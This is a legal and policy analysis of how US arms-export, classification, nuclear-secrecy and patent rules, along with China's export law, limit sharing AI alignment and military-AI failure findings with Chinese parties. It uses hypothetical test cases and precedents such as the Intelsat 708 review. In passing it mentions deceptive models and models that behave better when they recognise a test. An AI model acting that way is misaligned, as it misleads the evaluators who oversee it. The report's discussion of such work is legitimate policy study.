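Under the EAR, an American laboratory may send its unpublished report on deceptive models to a Chinese army unit that does no intelligence work and is not on the Entity List. If the laboratory's engineers then helped the unit apply the method to a weapon, they would need approval under the ITAR, the State Department's arms-export rules, and they would almost certainly not get it. The ITAR restrict alignment research only when it concerns a particular weapon, but they then apply even if the research is meant only to prevent accidents.

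### Defence articles, technical data and defence services

A defence article is any item or technical data on the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories run from firearms to submarines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* requires officials to treat something new as a defence article if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage".

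The list has no category for AI. An AI system is usually covered because it is part of a listed item, such as a missile, a military drone or a fire-control system, which aims weapons. A vehicle's autonomy can also determine whether it is listed. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026) describes a rule, effective on 19 October, that took some uncrewed underwater vehicles off the list. A vehicle of up to 8,000 pounds now stays under the relevant entry only if its maker specially designed it to do more than follow waypoints, hold its position and avoid collisions. The State Department also plans to review its controls on autonomous capabilities. In August it confirmed that certain software for analysing intelligence remains on the list, because exporters might have read a revised entry as excluding it (State Department, 2026). A company unsure whether the list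 covers its product can ask for an official decision, called a "commodity jurisdiction" determination.

eCFR's *Technical data* defines technical data as information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article. The term also covers software directly related to such an article and any invention the government has ordered kept secret. Because the definition includes testing and repair, most of a weapon's assurance file is technical data. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and general descriptions of a system.

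The Code of Federal Regulations defines "defence service" to include military training and the supply of technical data, as well as help with a defence article. Military training includes informal instruction and "military advice", and it need not involve any defence article. An American who taught Chinese officers when to distrust an AI system's recommendations might therefore provide a defence service even if the system were an ordinary commercial product. An academic who presented the same material at an open conference, with a few officers in the audience, would have a much better case that she was not training a foreign force.

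In July 2024, the State Department proposed widening the definition further to cover some military and intelligence assistance "regardless of a nexus to a defense article", in the words of Covington's *US Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules* (2024). The definition in force in June 2026 did not include this change.

### A general method and the same method in a weapon

Suppose a researcher uses photographs of animals to develop a way of training image-recognition models to flag objects they do not recognise instead of guessing. A defence contractor then builds the method into a targeting system, retrains the system on images from its own infrared camera, sets the level of uncertainty at which the system must refer a decision to a human operator, and tests it against decoys. The table shows how the ITAR would probably apply to each part of this work.

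| What someone wants to share with a foreign person | Probable status under the ITAR |
|---|---|
| A description of the method for image models in general | Not technical data |
| Code for the method, tested on animal photographs | Not technical data |
| The camera images and the level of doubt chosen for the targeting system | Technical data |
| Results showing which decoys deceive the system | Technical data |
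| The statement that the system asks an operator when it is unsure | Probably a general system description, so not technical data |
| Help for a foreign army in adding the method to its own targeting system | Defence service |

The ITAR's definition of technical data lacks the EAR's "peculiarly responsible" limit, so a contractor has less room to argue that a paragraph in its test report is too general to count as technical data. But a researcher's paper about a method does not become technical data just because a weapon uses the method, because the method works without the weapon and people can apply it without knowing anything about the weapon.

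An appeal court drew a similar line in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). The company had helped French firms with a technique for making missile parts that also had civilian uses, although the State Department had refused it a licence. The Ninth Circuit read the law narrowly to avoid restricting ordinary scientific speech, and ordered a new trial. It held that the law covers only information that relates directly to specific items on the Munitions List. If the information also has peaceful uses, the exporter must know or have reason to know that the recipient intends a military use. On that reasoning, an alignment researcher may describe a general method to a Chinese colleague, but she takes a serious risk if she knows that he wants it for a missile.

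Weapons work that produces a general technique is harder to judge. Engineers repairing a targeting system might discover a training technique that would improve any image model. The exclusion for principles "commonly taught" would not cover the technique, because it is too new to be taught. The engineers would have to argue that the technique, separated from the weapon's details, is not required for any defence article. That argument is reasonable, but the contractor would be wise to ask the State Department for a determination before relying on it.

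A rule the State Department proposed on 1 October 2026 would clarify the exclusion for general descriptions. According to Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026), it would exclude unclassified descriptions that say what a product does without explaining how, and performance descriptions that do not reveal specifications. An American contractor could then be more confident that the rules allow it to say its drone has a safeguard against attacking friendly troops. The explanation of how the safeguard works, which another state would need to copy it, would remain technical data.

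### Help that uses only public facts

Section 124.1 of the ITAR, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, is the rule most likely to surprise a researcher. It requires an American who provides a defence service to get approval from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, even if the work involves no technical data. The section expressly covers work that relies only on public-domain information.

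Suppose the researcher in the example publishes her paper and a Chinese military laboratory downloads it. She does not need a licence for this. If the laboratory then invites her to spend a week helping its engineers fit the method to the targeting computer of an anti-aircraft gun, she needs approval even if she takes only her own paper and a textbook, because the restriction applies to the help and not to the facts. The rule has some logic, since hands-on help can convey more than a paper. But it applies even if she only helps make the gun stop reliably when its crew orders it to.

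To ask for approval, the American submits a proposed "technical assistance agreement" to the Directorate. The agreement must identify the weapon as precisely as possible, for example by its military designation, and describe the assistance, the countries involved and the duration. It may not take effect until the Directorate approves it in writing, and the recipient may not pass the help on without permission. The covering letter must include the applicant's registration number with the Directorate, which most AI researchers, unlike defence contractors, do not have.

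The ITAR distinguish reliability from capability in one place, section 124.2. Under this exemption, Americans may maintain certain unclassified American-made equipment for the governments of NATO countries, Australia and Japan without a technical assistance agreement. They may make the equipment more reliable, for example by increasing the average time between failures, but they may not improve its performance. This resembles the distinction that advocates of sharing safety findings with rivals want the law to draw. But the exemption is only for allies, and it excludes source code, design methodology and engineering analysis, so even an ally could not use it to obtain a proper explanation of why an AI system had failed.

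### The policy of denial and the ban on arms sales to China

Section 126.1 of the ITAR lists the countries for which the United States has a policy of refusing arms-export licences. FindLaw's copy, current in January 2025, puts China in the strictest group with Belarus, Burma, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Entries for many other countries contain exceptions that let officials consider, for example, non-lethal equipment for humanitarian or protective use in several African countries and government space cooperation with Russia. China's entry has no exception that could cover a safety finding.

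The State Department removed Syria from the list on 1 October 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026), two weeks after removing Ethiopia. Most licensing exemptions do not apply to listed countries. The few that do mainly serve transfers by or for the US government (State Department, 2025).

The section also bars anyone from making a "proposal or presentation" to supply defence articles or services to a listed country without approval. A proposal or presentation is a communication detailed enough for the other side to decide whether to buy the article or enter an agreement. An American who tells a Chinese general that both countries should study why targeting systems fail has not made one, but an American who sends him a plan for testing his army's drones, with a price and a timetable, probably has. Anyone who knows or has reason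 to know of such a proposal or transfer must immediately inform the State Department. That duty could fall on a colleague or workshop organiser who took no part in it.

China is also subject to a statutory ban. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales in June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Congress wrote the suspension into section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for 1990 and 1991, which became law in February 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *China* lists the ban on exporting defence articles and services among American sanctions on the country. State Department officials therefore could not permit military safety work with China simply by amending their own list. The President can lift the statutory suspension, in whole or in part, by reporting to Congress that China has made progress on political reform or that lifting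 it is in the national interest. Presidents did so repeatedly in the 1990s to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites.

### The Intelsat 708 review

One of those launches led to the closest precedent for sharing a failure analysis with China. On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket on its first flight veered off course seconds after liftoff from Xichang and crashed into a hillside. Chinese officials reported six deaths. The crash destroyed Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral.

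Before covering further launches, insurers wanted outsiders to check China's explanation. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold the launches, accepted a review committee chaired by a Loral executive, Wah Lim. Its members included engineers from Loral and Hughes, both American satellite makers, and from European companies. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May. Neither Loral nor Hughes had a State Department licence for the review.

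The Chinese investigators had traced the crash to a broken wire in the inertial measurement unit, which senses a rocket's movements so that the guidance system can steer it. A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that the reviewers had doubted this explanation and pointed out that another part of the unit, the "follow-up frame", might be responsible. Chinese engineers later concluded that it was. The reviewers also recommended better testing and quality control. On 10 May Loral sent the reviewers' preliminary report to Great Wall, before the State Department had seen it. Loral formally disclosed the transfer to the department in June.

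The government took this seriously because space rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology. A Pentagon assessment in May 1997 concluded that the companies had performed a defence service without a licence, and that China was likely to make its rockets and missiles, especially their guidance systems, more reliable as a result. The Cox committee judged that China could adapt the Long March 3B's guidance system for mobile intercontinental missiles, although it would probably prefer a better system if it had one. The committee also thought that the Chinese engineers had learned from watching Western specialists diagnose a failure, and could apply what they learned to any missile.

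Loral replied in 1998 that the Chinese had investigated the crash themselves and found a simple wiring defect. It said the review committee had only assessed their conclusions for the insurers, had given no advice on repairing the rocket and had passed on no significant technology. The company admitted that it had broken its own policy by sending the report before consulting the State Department. *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment* (1999), by scholars at Stanford University, also argued that the House committee had exaggerated the military value of what China learned. The government's case is stronger on the narrower question of what the reviewers did. If someone has settled on the wrong explanation of a failure, telling them where else to look helps them, even if they find the fault themselves.

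Neither dispute went to trial, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the companies. In January 2002 Loral signed a consent agreement with the State Department and accepted a civil penalty of $20 million, including $6 million to be spent on its own compliance with the export rules. In March 2003 Hughes Electronics and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million. The department had accused them of 123 violations, some concerning an earlier Long March failure in 1995. The two companies expressed regret for not obtaining the necessary licences.

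Congress responded before the settlements by moving communications satellites to the Munitions List in 1999, where most stayed until 2014. The ITAR also gained a rule, section 124.15, that requires Americans to get separate approval to help investigate a failed foreign launch, even if they had a licence to export the satellite, and requires Pentagon officials to monitor the work.

The case matters for AI because it shows that a failure analysis can be a defence service even if the analysts only want a safe commercial product, and that questions and criticism can count as assistance. An American engineer would be doing roughly what the reviewers did if they read a Chinese report on a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle and advised its writers to check the training images before blaming the camera.

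The case has little bearing on AI systems that are not weapons. Launch vehicles are on the Munitions List whatever they carry, whereas chatbots and most other commercial models are not, so a joint review of a chatbot's failure would not become a defence service by analogy. The companies settled, so no court ruled on how much advice counts as a defence service. Nobody argued that the United States would be safer if Chinese missiles worked better. A government might reasonably fear a reliable enemy missile and still want the enemy's early-warning system to avoid false alarms. The ITAR would restrict help with either if it were on the Munitions List.

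### The Roth case and criminal intent

The Intelsat reviewers worked for large companies that paid civil penalties, but John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison. He worked with a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on a US Air Force contract that used plasma actuators to control drones in flight. These devices use electrically charged gas to change the flow of air over a wing. Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's data in Tennessee. In 2006 he also took project documents on a lecture trip to China.

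In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting defence articles and services without a licence. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company and one of its physicists, Daniel Sherman, pleaded guilty in related cases.

The Arms Export Control Act punishes only "willful" violations. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth argued that the government therefore had to prove he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held instead that a defendant must know that his conduct is unlawful, but need not know that the item is on the list. There was ample evidence that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, including a warning from the university's export-control officer before he left for China. The court also rejected his argument that the project's data were outside the list.

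A researcher who does not realise that she needs a licence does not commit this crime. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, overturned a conviction on similar grounds in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), because the government had not shown that a man who tried to export riflescopes knew he needed a licence. The State Department can still impose a civil penalty for an honest mistake. But once a university's lawyers have told a scientist that certain data are restricted, she cannot defend herself by saying that she thought the exchange would make the world safer, because a good motive does not show that she was unaware of the law.

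Roth was helping to develop a weapon and did not claim to be preventing accidents, so the case does not show how prosecutors would treat someone trying to prevent them. For laboratories with military contracts, the case mainly matters for how they assign their own staff. A contractor that assigned a Chinese citizen on a work visa to investigate why a targeting system had failed would need State Department approval, which is practically impossible to get under the policy of denial.

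### Test case 5: an unclassified failure analysis

In test case 5, a defence contractor holds an analysis, which nobody has classified, of why a military AI system failed. Suppose the system was meant to identify tanks but learned to recognise the churned-up ground around them, because most of the tanks in its training images stood on such ground. In a trial, it marked a ploughed field containing a tractor as a target. The contractor knows that Chinese engineers may be making the same mistake and wants to send them the analysis.

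The contractor may not share its analysis with anyone in China without State Department approval, and it should expect a refusal. The analysis is technical data because it explains how a defence article fails and how to repair it, even if it carries no secrecy marking. The policy of denial covers the whole of China, so sharing the analysis with a civilian university there requires the same approval as sharing it with the army. The contractor's work for the Pentagon adds a further restriction. ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* notes that ITAR information under a Pentagon contract is "controlled unclassified information", which contractors must protect although it is not secret.

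The contractor could not avoid the problem by posting the report on its website, because the ITAR's public-domain rule would first require the responsible agency's approval.

The contractor can share some of the report's findings. Universities teach that an image model may learn the background instead of the object, so anyone may share that fact with anyone. If the engineers developed a new test for this kind of error, they could reproduce the error in a civilian model trained on public photographs of farm vehicles and write a paper on the test using that model. The paper would contain nothing about the weapon and would probably be outside the ITAR. The contractor should still ask the State Department for a determination and check that its Pentagon contract allows publication, because a paper on tractors from a company known to make targeting systems could hint at a weakness in those systems.

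The American thresholds and test scores would do little to make the Chinese system safer, because it has different cameras and training images, but they would be very useful for deceiving the American system. The Chinese engineers could use the general test, but an American engineer could not lawfully help them apply it to their own targeting system, even if she relied only on the published paper.

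## Classification of military assurance work

The defence contractor in test case 5 could ask the State Department for permission to send its failure analysis abroad. If an official had classified the analysis, that permission would not have been enough, and the contractor could not have shown the document to most American scientists either. Test findings on military AI are often secret, but private alignment research almost never is unless it touches on nuclear weapons or appears in a patent application.

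### Who may classify, and what

The classification rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and his successors have kept. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) still cited the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), and ISOO issued further guidance on classified information that September.

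Information becomes classified only if an official decides that it should be, and the decision must meet four conditions:

- The official is an "original classification authority", meaning the President, the Vice President, an agency head or someone who holds the power by written delegation.
- The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone produce it.
- The information concerns one of eight subjects. The most relevant to AI are weapons systems, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems.
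- The official expects that disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage from disclosure must be serious for information to be classified Secret and exceptionally grave for Top Secret. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level should choose the lower. Officials may not use classification to hide errors or prevent embarrassment.

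The Pentagon makes classification decisions program by program. Under the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), the responsible official records them in a guide that lists which facts about a system are classified, at what level and for how long. The official must review the guide at least every five years. The department's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* drew on 44 parts of the department with authority to classify. Two programs that find the same fault in similar AI systems could therefore treat it differently.

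Most people who mark a document "Secret" have no original classification authority. They apply a classification guide or copy the markings from an earlier document, which Executive Order 13526 calls derivative classification.

### Private research and military contracts

If a laboratory discovers at its own expense that its models behave better when they recognise a test, no official can classify the finding, however useful it might be to an enemy, because the government does not own or control it and did not commission it. An official could classify the same finding if the Air Force had paid for the research. A laboratory that hopes to publish should therefore settle whether its findings can be classified before it signs a contract.

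The order's protection for basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" applies even if the government paid for the work. An Air Force-funded study of why image-recognition models are overconfident about unfamiliar pictures would probably qualify, but a study of why a particular missile's seeker is overconfident would not. For research in between, the official has to judge how clear the connection is. Under NSDD-189, the agency should make that judgment before it awards the grant.

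More alignment research may soon become eligible for classification. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump told national-security agencies to prioritise research on the reliability, robustness, "steerability" and "controllability" of AI. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. Findings from work that the agencies do or commission would be government information, and officials could classify them if they met the other conditions for classification.

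It is less clear how classification applies to government tests of private models. Under the voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026, developers give the government access to certain advanced models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models the scheme covers, as Lennett notes. The company owns the model, but what government testers find out about it is government information. If they discovered that the model could break into a certain kind of network, an official could classify the finding, and the company could not share it.

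The company would remain free to share what it had found on its own. But engineers who have seen both the company's results and the government's may struggle to show which they are describing. A company would be wise to keep dated records of its own tests before the government's begin, and to let some of its safety researchers stay out of the classified work.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

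The Atomic Energy Act sets separate classification rules for nuclear weapons data. Its Restricted Data category, which lawyers often call "born secret", covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

The main test of this idea came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the bomb's basic principle from published sources, interviews and factory visits. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted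 that it was not a do-it-yourself guide.

The magazine appealed. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, after the injunction had kept it out of print for about six months. Because no appeals court ruled, it remains uncertain whether the First Amendment allows the government to treat a private citizen's own deductions as secret. The Act's provisions on such deductions have not changed.

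AI models can combine scattered public facts much faster than Morland did. If a model produced a working explanation of part of a nuclear weapon, the usual reading of the law is that the answer would be Restricted Data as soon as it was produced. A tester without a clearance could hold nuclear secrets without knowing it, because judging whether the answer is correct requires already knowing them. The biological answers in test case 3 may need an export licence, but no law automatically makes them secret.

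Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, evaluates its models for nuclear risks. The company said it does not publish the results and receives only general measures and guidance. Even a list of right and wrong answers would be sensitive, because marking an answer as right confirms a secret. The two organisations also built a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests.

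An American laboratory could tell a Chinese one that it uses such a classifier and describe the technique in general terms, but it could not share the weapons knowledge behind the program. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will give an advantage to a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison, and a person who intends that advantage faces up to life. A researcher who shared Restricted Data to help a Chinese model refuse nuclear questions more reliably would have a weak defence, despite the good purpose.

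Similar limits apply to a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. Findings on an AI system that helps manage nuclear forces could fall into this category. The US government may share information in either category with another state only under a formal agreement for cooperation, and the agreements that cover weapons information are with allies such as Britain.

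### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private inventions that the government neither owns nor funded. The Patent Office shows the defence agencies any applications that might affect national security. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, mostly on government-funded inventions.

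An inventor can claim compensation for losses caused by a secrecy order. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had designed in his academic research. The government withdrew the order within weeks, after he and his university protested publicly. An AI laboratory could face a similar order if it tried to patent a method for detecting hidden behaviour in models and the NSA wanted to keep that method from other states.

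A laboratory that never applies for a patent avoids the problem, and many keep their training methods as trade secrets or publish them as papers. But a company that wants to file a Chinese patent application for a method invented in the United States needs a licence from the US Patent Office, unless six months have passed since it filed in the United States and no secrecy order applies.

### Why test findings tend to be secret

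Assurance work concentrates on a weapon's weaknesses, unlike most military secrets, which concern its capabilities. An enemy can often use information about a weakness at once. If testers find that a drone's vision system mistakes wet roads for rivers, an enemy who learns this can choose when and where to move vehicles. The flaw probably exists in every drone that runs the same model, and correcting it may require new data, retraining and more tests.

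The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to evaluate the consequences of a system's errors and vulnerabilities, and to record negative results and emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that the designers did not plan. Testers must also withhold one set of test data from the system's developers, so that the developers cannot train the system to pass. The manual mainly covers systems that learn from labelled examples. It does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, although much alignment research concerns both.

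The official in charge of a military program decides which results to classify. The Pentagon's manual on classification guides has an appendix on making that choice, which includes a heading on the analysis of vulnerabilities and weaknesses. Few completed guides are public, so outsiders usually cannot tell how a program treats its test results. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), the Navy captain who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI said he had to produce guidelines on classification for the military's use of language models before his mission was complete.

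General methods are often public. A Chinese military engineer can read both the manual on testing and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which has no limit on who may receive it. But in future some methods may be secret as well as the results, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI "at appropriate classification levels". Officials would then consider which to publish.

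In an older case, the US government published part of a finding and withheld the rest. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, largely automatic American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated and in January 2005 released a short summary instead of the full report. According to the summary, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly, operators were trained to trust the software, and crews needed more control over the system. Engineers in any country could learn from these findings, but the public did not get the detailed performance data, which an air force planning to attack a Patriot battery would have wanted.

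### What secrecy does to the work

Classification reduces the number of people who can check a finding. To read classified work, a person must be found eligible for access, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning they require the information for a lawful government task. A university interpretability expert who could spot an error in the analysis normally meets none of these conditions, and foreign citizens are rarely eligible. Some programs restrict access further through special access rules.

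Secrecy also limits which tools testers can use. ISOO guidance (2026) forbids government staff from entering classified information into an internet-connected AI system unless the environment is approved for it. A tester therefore cannot paste a secret failure log into an unapproved commercial model to find out what went wrong. The agency needs an approved copy on its own network, which may lack the newest research tools.

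Researchers cannot publish classified assurance work, so other scientists do not learn of the problems it finds and may repeat them. Staff who hold clearances generally have to submit later writing on the subject for official review, even after they leave.

Anyone who quotes, summarises or paraphrases a classified finding must carry its markings over to the new document. A report that draws on several classified sources takes the longest classification period among them. A training course or a proposal for a new safeguard can therefore become classified, although the order directs writers to put a small classified portion in a separate annex where practicable. Engineers who retrain a model on classified test images would probably have to treat its weights as classified too, because the model might reproduce some of what it learned.

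Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. For example, ten unclassified reports of a drone getting lost might together show that it always gets lost near a certain type of radar.

Secrecy normally lasts ten years, but the classifying official can set an earlier date or extend it to as much as 25 years. Agencies can keep some information secret for longer, including details whose release would weaken advanced technology in a current weapon. Even after ten years, a released finding may describe a kind of AI model that nobody still uses.

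A cleared person who thinks a finding should not be secret may challenge the decision, and the order protects them from retaliation. Appeals go to a panel of officials from several agencies. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were pending in August 2026, and over half had reached the panel because an agency had missed its deadlines. The new procedures may shorten the queue, but a tester who wants to warn others about a fault this year cannot count on an appeal being decided in time.

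### Declassification and foreign disclosure

The government has two lawful ways to let a rival see a classified finding. It can declassify the finding, which ends its secrecy for everyone, or use foreign disclosure, which shares it with one government while keeping it classified.

An agency can declassify information it classified (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The official who classified it can make that decision, as can a successor, a supervisor or someone with written authority to declassify. The agency must declassify information once it no longer meets the standard for classification. In exceptional cases, an agency head may release information that still meets the standard because the public interest outweighs the expected damage from disclosure. Preventing another country's AI from accidentally starting a war could be such an interest, but the executive order gives no one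 the right to have a court weigh it.

Declassification is hard to reverse and makes the finding available to criminals and every other foreign army. It also does not by itself lift export controls, so the ITAR could still apply, as they do to the unclassified analysis in test case 5.

Foreign disclosure lets a government tell one rival about a danger without telling the world. Under the classification order, an agency may give a foreign government information that came from another agency if that agency consents, if the President directs it, or if a law or directive allows it. Most decisions about military information follow the National Disclosure Policy, which is overseen by a committee from the State Department, the Pentagon and the armed services. The policy sets the highest classification level that each country may receive in each category of information, such as military equipment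 or applied research. Disclosure officers in each service decide individual cases within those limits. Anything beyond them requires an exception from the committee, the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary.

Before approving a release, officials have to conclude that:

- it is consistent with American foreign policy towards the recipient;
- it does not endanger American military security;
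- the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does;
- the United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth;
- the release contains no more than its purpose requires.

These tests suit an ally that is buying an aircraft. China could offer the required protection against third countries, but the United States keeps details of its weapons secret mainly from China. The benefit test is more promising, since the United States would gain if a Chinese system stopped raising false alarms. But an official would have to show that this gain exceeded the loss, and the policy offers no method for comparing a lower risk of accidental war with a weaker American position in a deliberate one.

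Congress has added a restriction that applies only to China. Section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for the 2000 financial year forbids the Secretary of Defense to approve contacts with the Chinese armed forces that would create a national-security risk through "inappropriate exposure" in listed areas, including advanced military capabilities, access to Pentagon laboratories and the release of classified information. The law exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian work. A defence secretary might argue that a carefully limited warning about AI accidents creates no such risk, but should expect to defend that argument before Congress.

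Before talks begin, disclosure officers also have to decide what can be released. Pentagon policy requires officials to avoid giving a foreign government the false impression that the United States will release something, so a delegation needs permission before it offers to exchange test results. Federal law also makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for a federal employee to give classified information to a foreign government's agent unless the President or the head of the agency has authorised it.

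The President can order a release that officials would refuse under the ordinary process, unless a statute forbids it. Presidents have approved unusual exchanges, including discussions with Moscow about nuclear locking devices.

In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life, the order allows an agency head to authorise the disclosure of classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible. The information stays classified afterwards, and the wording does not exclude foreign officials. If an American drone stopped obeying its operators and headed for a Chinese ship, the Secretary of Defense might use this power to tell the ship's commanders how to avoid it. The power would not cover a technical exchange intended to prevent future incidents.

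Classification could also restrict what the United States received in an exchange. If Chinese officials gave it a test report in confidence, American officials would have to protect the report as "foreign government information", whose unauthorised release the order presumes to be damaging. Without Beijing's agreement, they could not publish it for other countries to use. The same protection covers the results of a joint study if the two governments agree to keep them confidential.

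### Test case 6: classified findings on a system in use

In test case 6, a government tester holds classified findings on an AI system that the armed forces already use. Suppose the system helps a warship's crew decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. It combines reports from two radars and gives a higher confidence when they agree. The tester finds that one kind of interference causes the same error in both radars, so the system reports a hostile aircraft with high confidence when none is there. In trials, crews nearly always accept the report. The tester believes Chinese ships may carry systems with the same weakness and wants to warn Chinese engineers.

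The tester may not share these findings without authorization. They include a general lesson that might be shareable and details that are not, as the table shows.

| What the tester wants to share | Probable status | How it could lawfully reach China |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's published guidance on testing AI systems | Public | Anyone may send it |
| Published research showing that people under time pressure trust confident machines too much | Public | Anyone may send it, without adding that the secret tests confirmed it |
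| The lesson that two sensors with a common fault do not confirm each other, as the tester's report states it | Depends on the marking of that paragraph and on the program's guide | After the agency reviews it for public release |
| How often the system fails, and how often crews accept its errors | Classified | Declassification or foreign disclosure |
| The type of interference that causes the error | Classified | Declassification or foreign disclosure, and approval is very unlikely |

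The third row matters most, and a well-meaning tester is most likely to make a mistake there. If the tester takes the lesson about sensors from a secret paragraph and puts it in simpler words, the new sentence is still classified, even though statisticians have long known that two measurements with a shared source of error are weaker evidence than they appear. The tester's agency has to decide whether the lesson reveals anything about the ship. It might well conclude that it does not, since the principle applies equally to medical scanners and self-driving cars.

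Even a harmless lesson can reveal sensitive information through its source, as with the contractor's paper in test case 5, or through its timing. The agency could reduce this risk by paying a university to study the problem with civilian sensors and publish the results. The researchers would not need the ship's data, and Chinese engineers could read the paper. This would take longer than a direct warning, and the paper might not cover the kind of interference that matters at sea.

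Foreign disclosure would be the proper route for anything more specific. The agency might agree to tell Chinese officials that systems of this type can produce confident false alarms and that commanders should check them against a separate source. That would give Beijing a reason to test its own ships without revealing how to deceive American ones. A request to disclose the type of interference would almost certainly fail, at least until the Navy had corrected the fault on every ship, because the facts that would help China prevent a false alarm would also let it cause one.

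## Secrecy and export laws in China, Britain and the European Union

Even if Washington let the Navy tester in test case 6 warn Chinese engineers, the engineers would need their own government's permission to reply with results from Chinese ships. An exchange therefore requires both governments' permission, while a warning requires only the sender's. China's rules resemble the American ones in outline, but they leave more to officials' judgment and give researchers fewer written exclusions to rely on.

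### What China counts as an export

China's Export Control Law, which the Commerce Ministry drafted, took effect in December 2020, according to NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 2, in the English text of China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items, and other goods, technologies and services related to national security, along with technical materials and data about them. An item is exported when someone moves it out of China, or when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides it to a foreigner. The second part resembles the American deemed-export rule but depends on the provider's nationality, not the location, so a Chinese engineer who explains a controlled technique to an American in Singapore has exported it.

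Chinese regulations that took effect in December 2024 set out detailed rules for dual-use items. In a translation by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, these are items that have civilian uses and either have military uses or help to enhance "military potential". Exports include gifts, exhibitions, cooperation and aid, according to *中国両用品目輸出管理条例* (2024), a Japanese translation by CISTEC, a Tokyo centre that advises exporters. A laboratory therefore cannot avoid the controls by giving its findings away.

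The Commerce Ministry decides on licences, normally within 45 working days. Its control list came into force with the regulations and has about 700 entries, none of which covers alignment methods or language models as such. A Chinese counterpart of the alignment report in test case 2 would therefore not ordinarily need a licence.

However, Article 12 of the law also requires a licence for unlisted technology if the exporter knows or should know, or the ministry has told it, that the technology may endanger national security and interests. The American rules for unlisted items mostly apply to particular recipients and military uses, whereas this clause depends only on the danger. A careful Chinese laboratory would ask the ministry before sending an important unpublished result to a competitor in California. If it sends controlled technology without a licence and earns nothing from the transfer,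 the fine is between 500,000 and 5 million yuan, or very roughly $70,000 to $700,000. China Justice Observer (2020) notes that exporters can also face criminal charges and that the law applies to people outside China whose violations endanger its security.

China also restricts exports by recipient. In December 2024 the Commerce Ministry banned exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. Several American AI developers work for the Pentagon, so a Chinese sender of a listed technology has to check who the American recipient's customers are, much as an American sender has to check Zhipu's.

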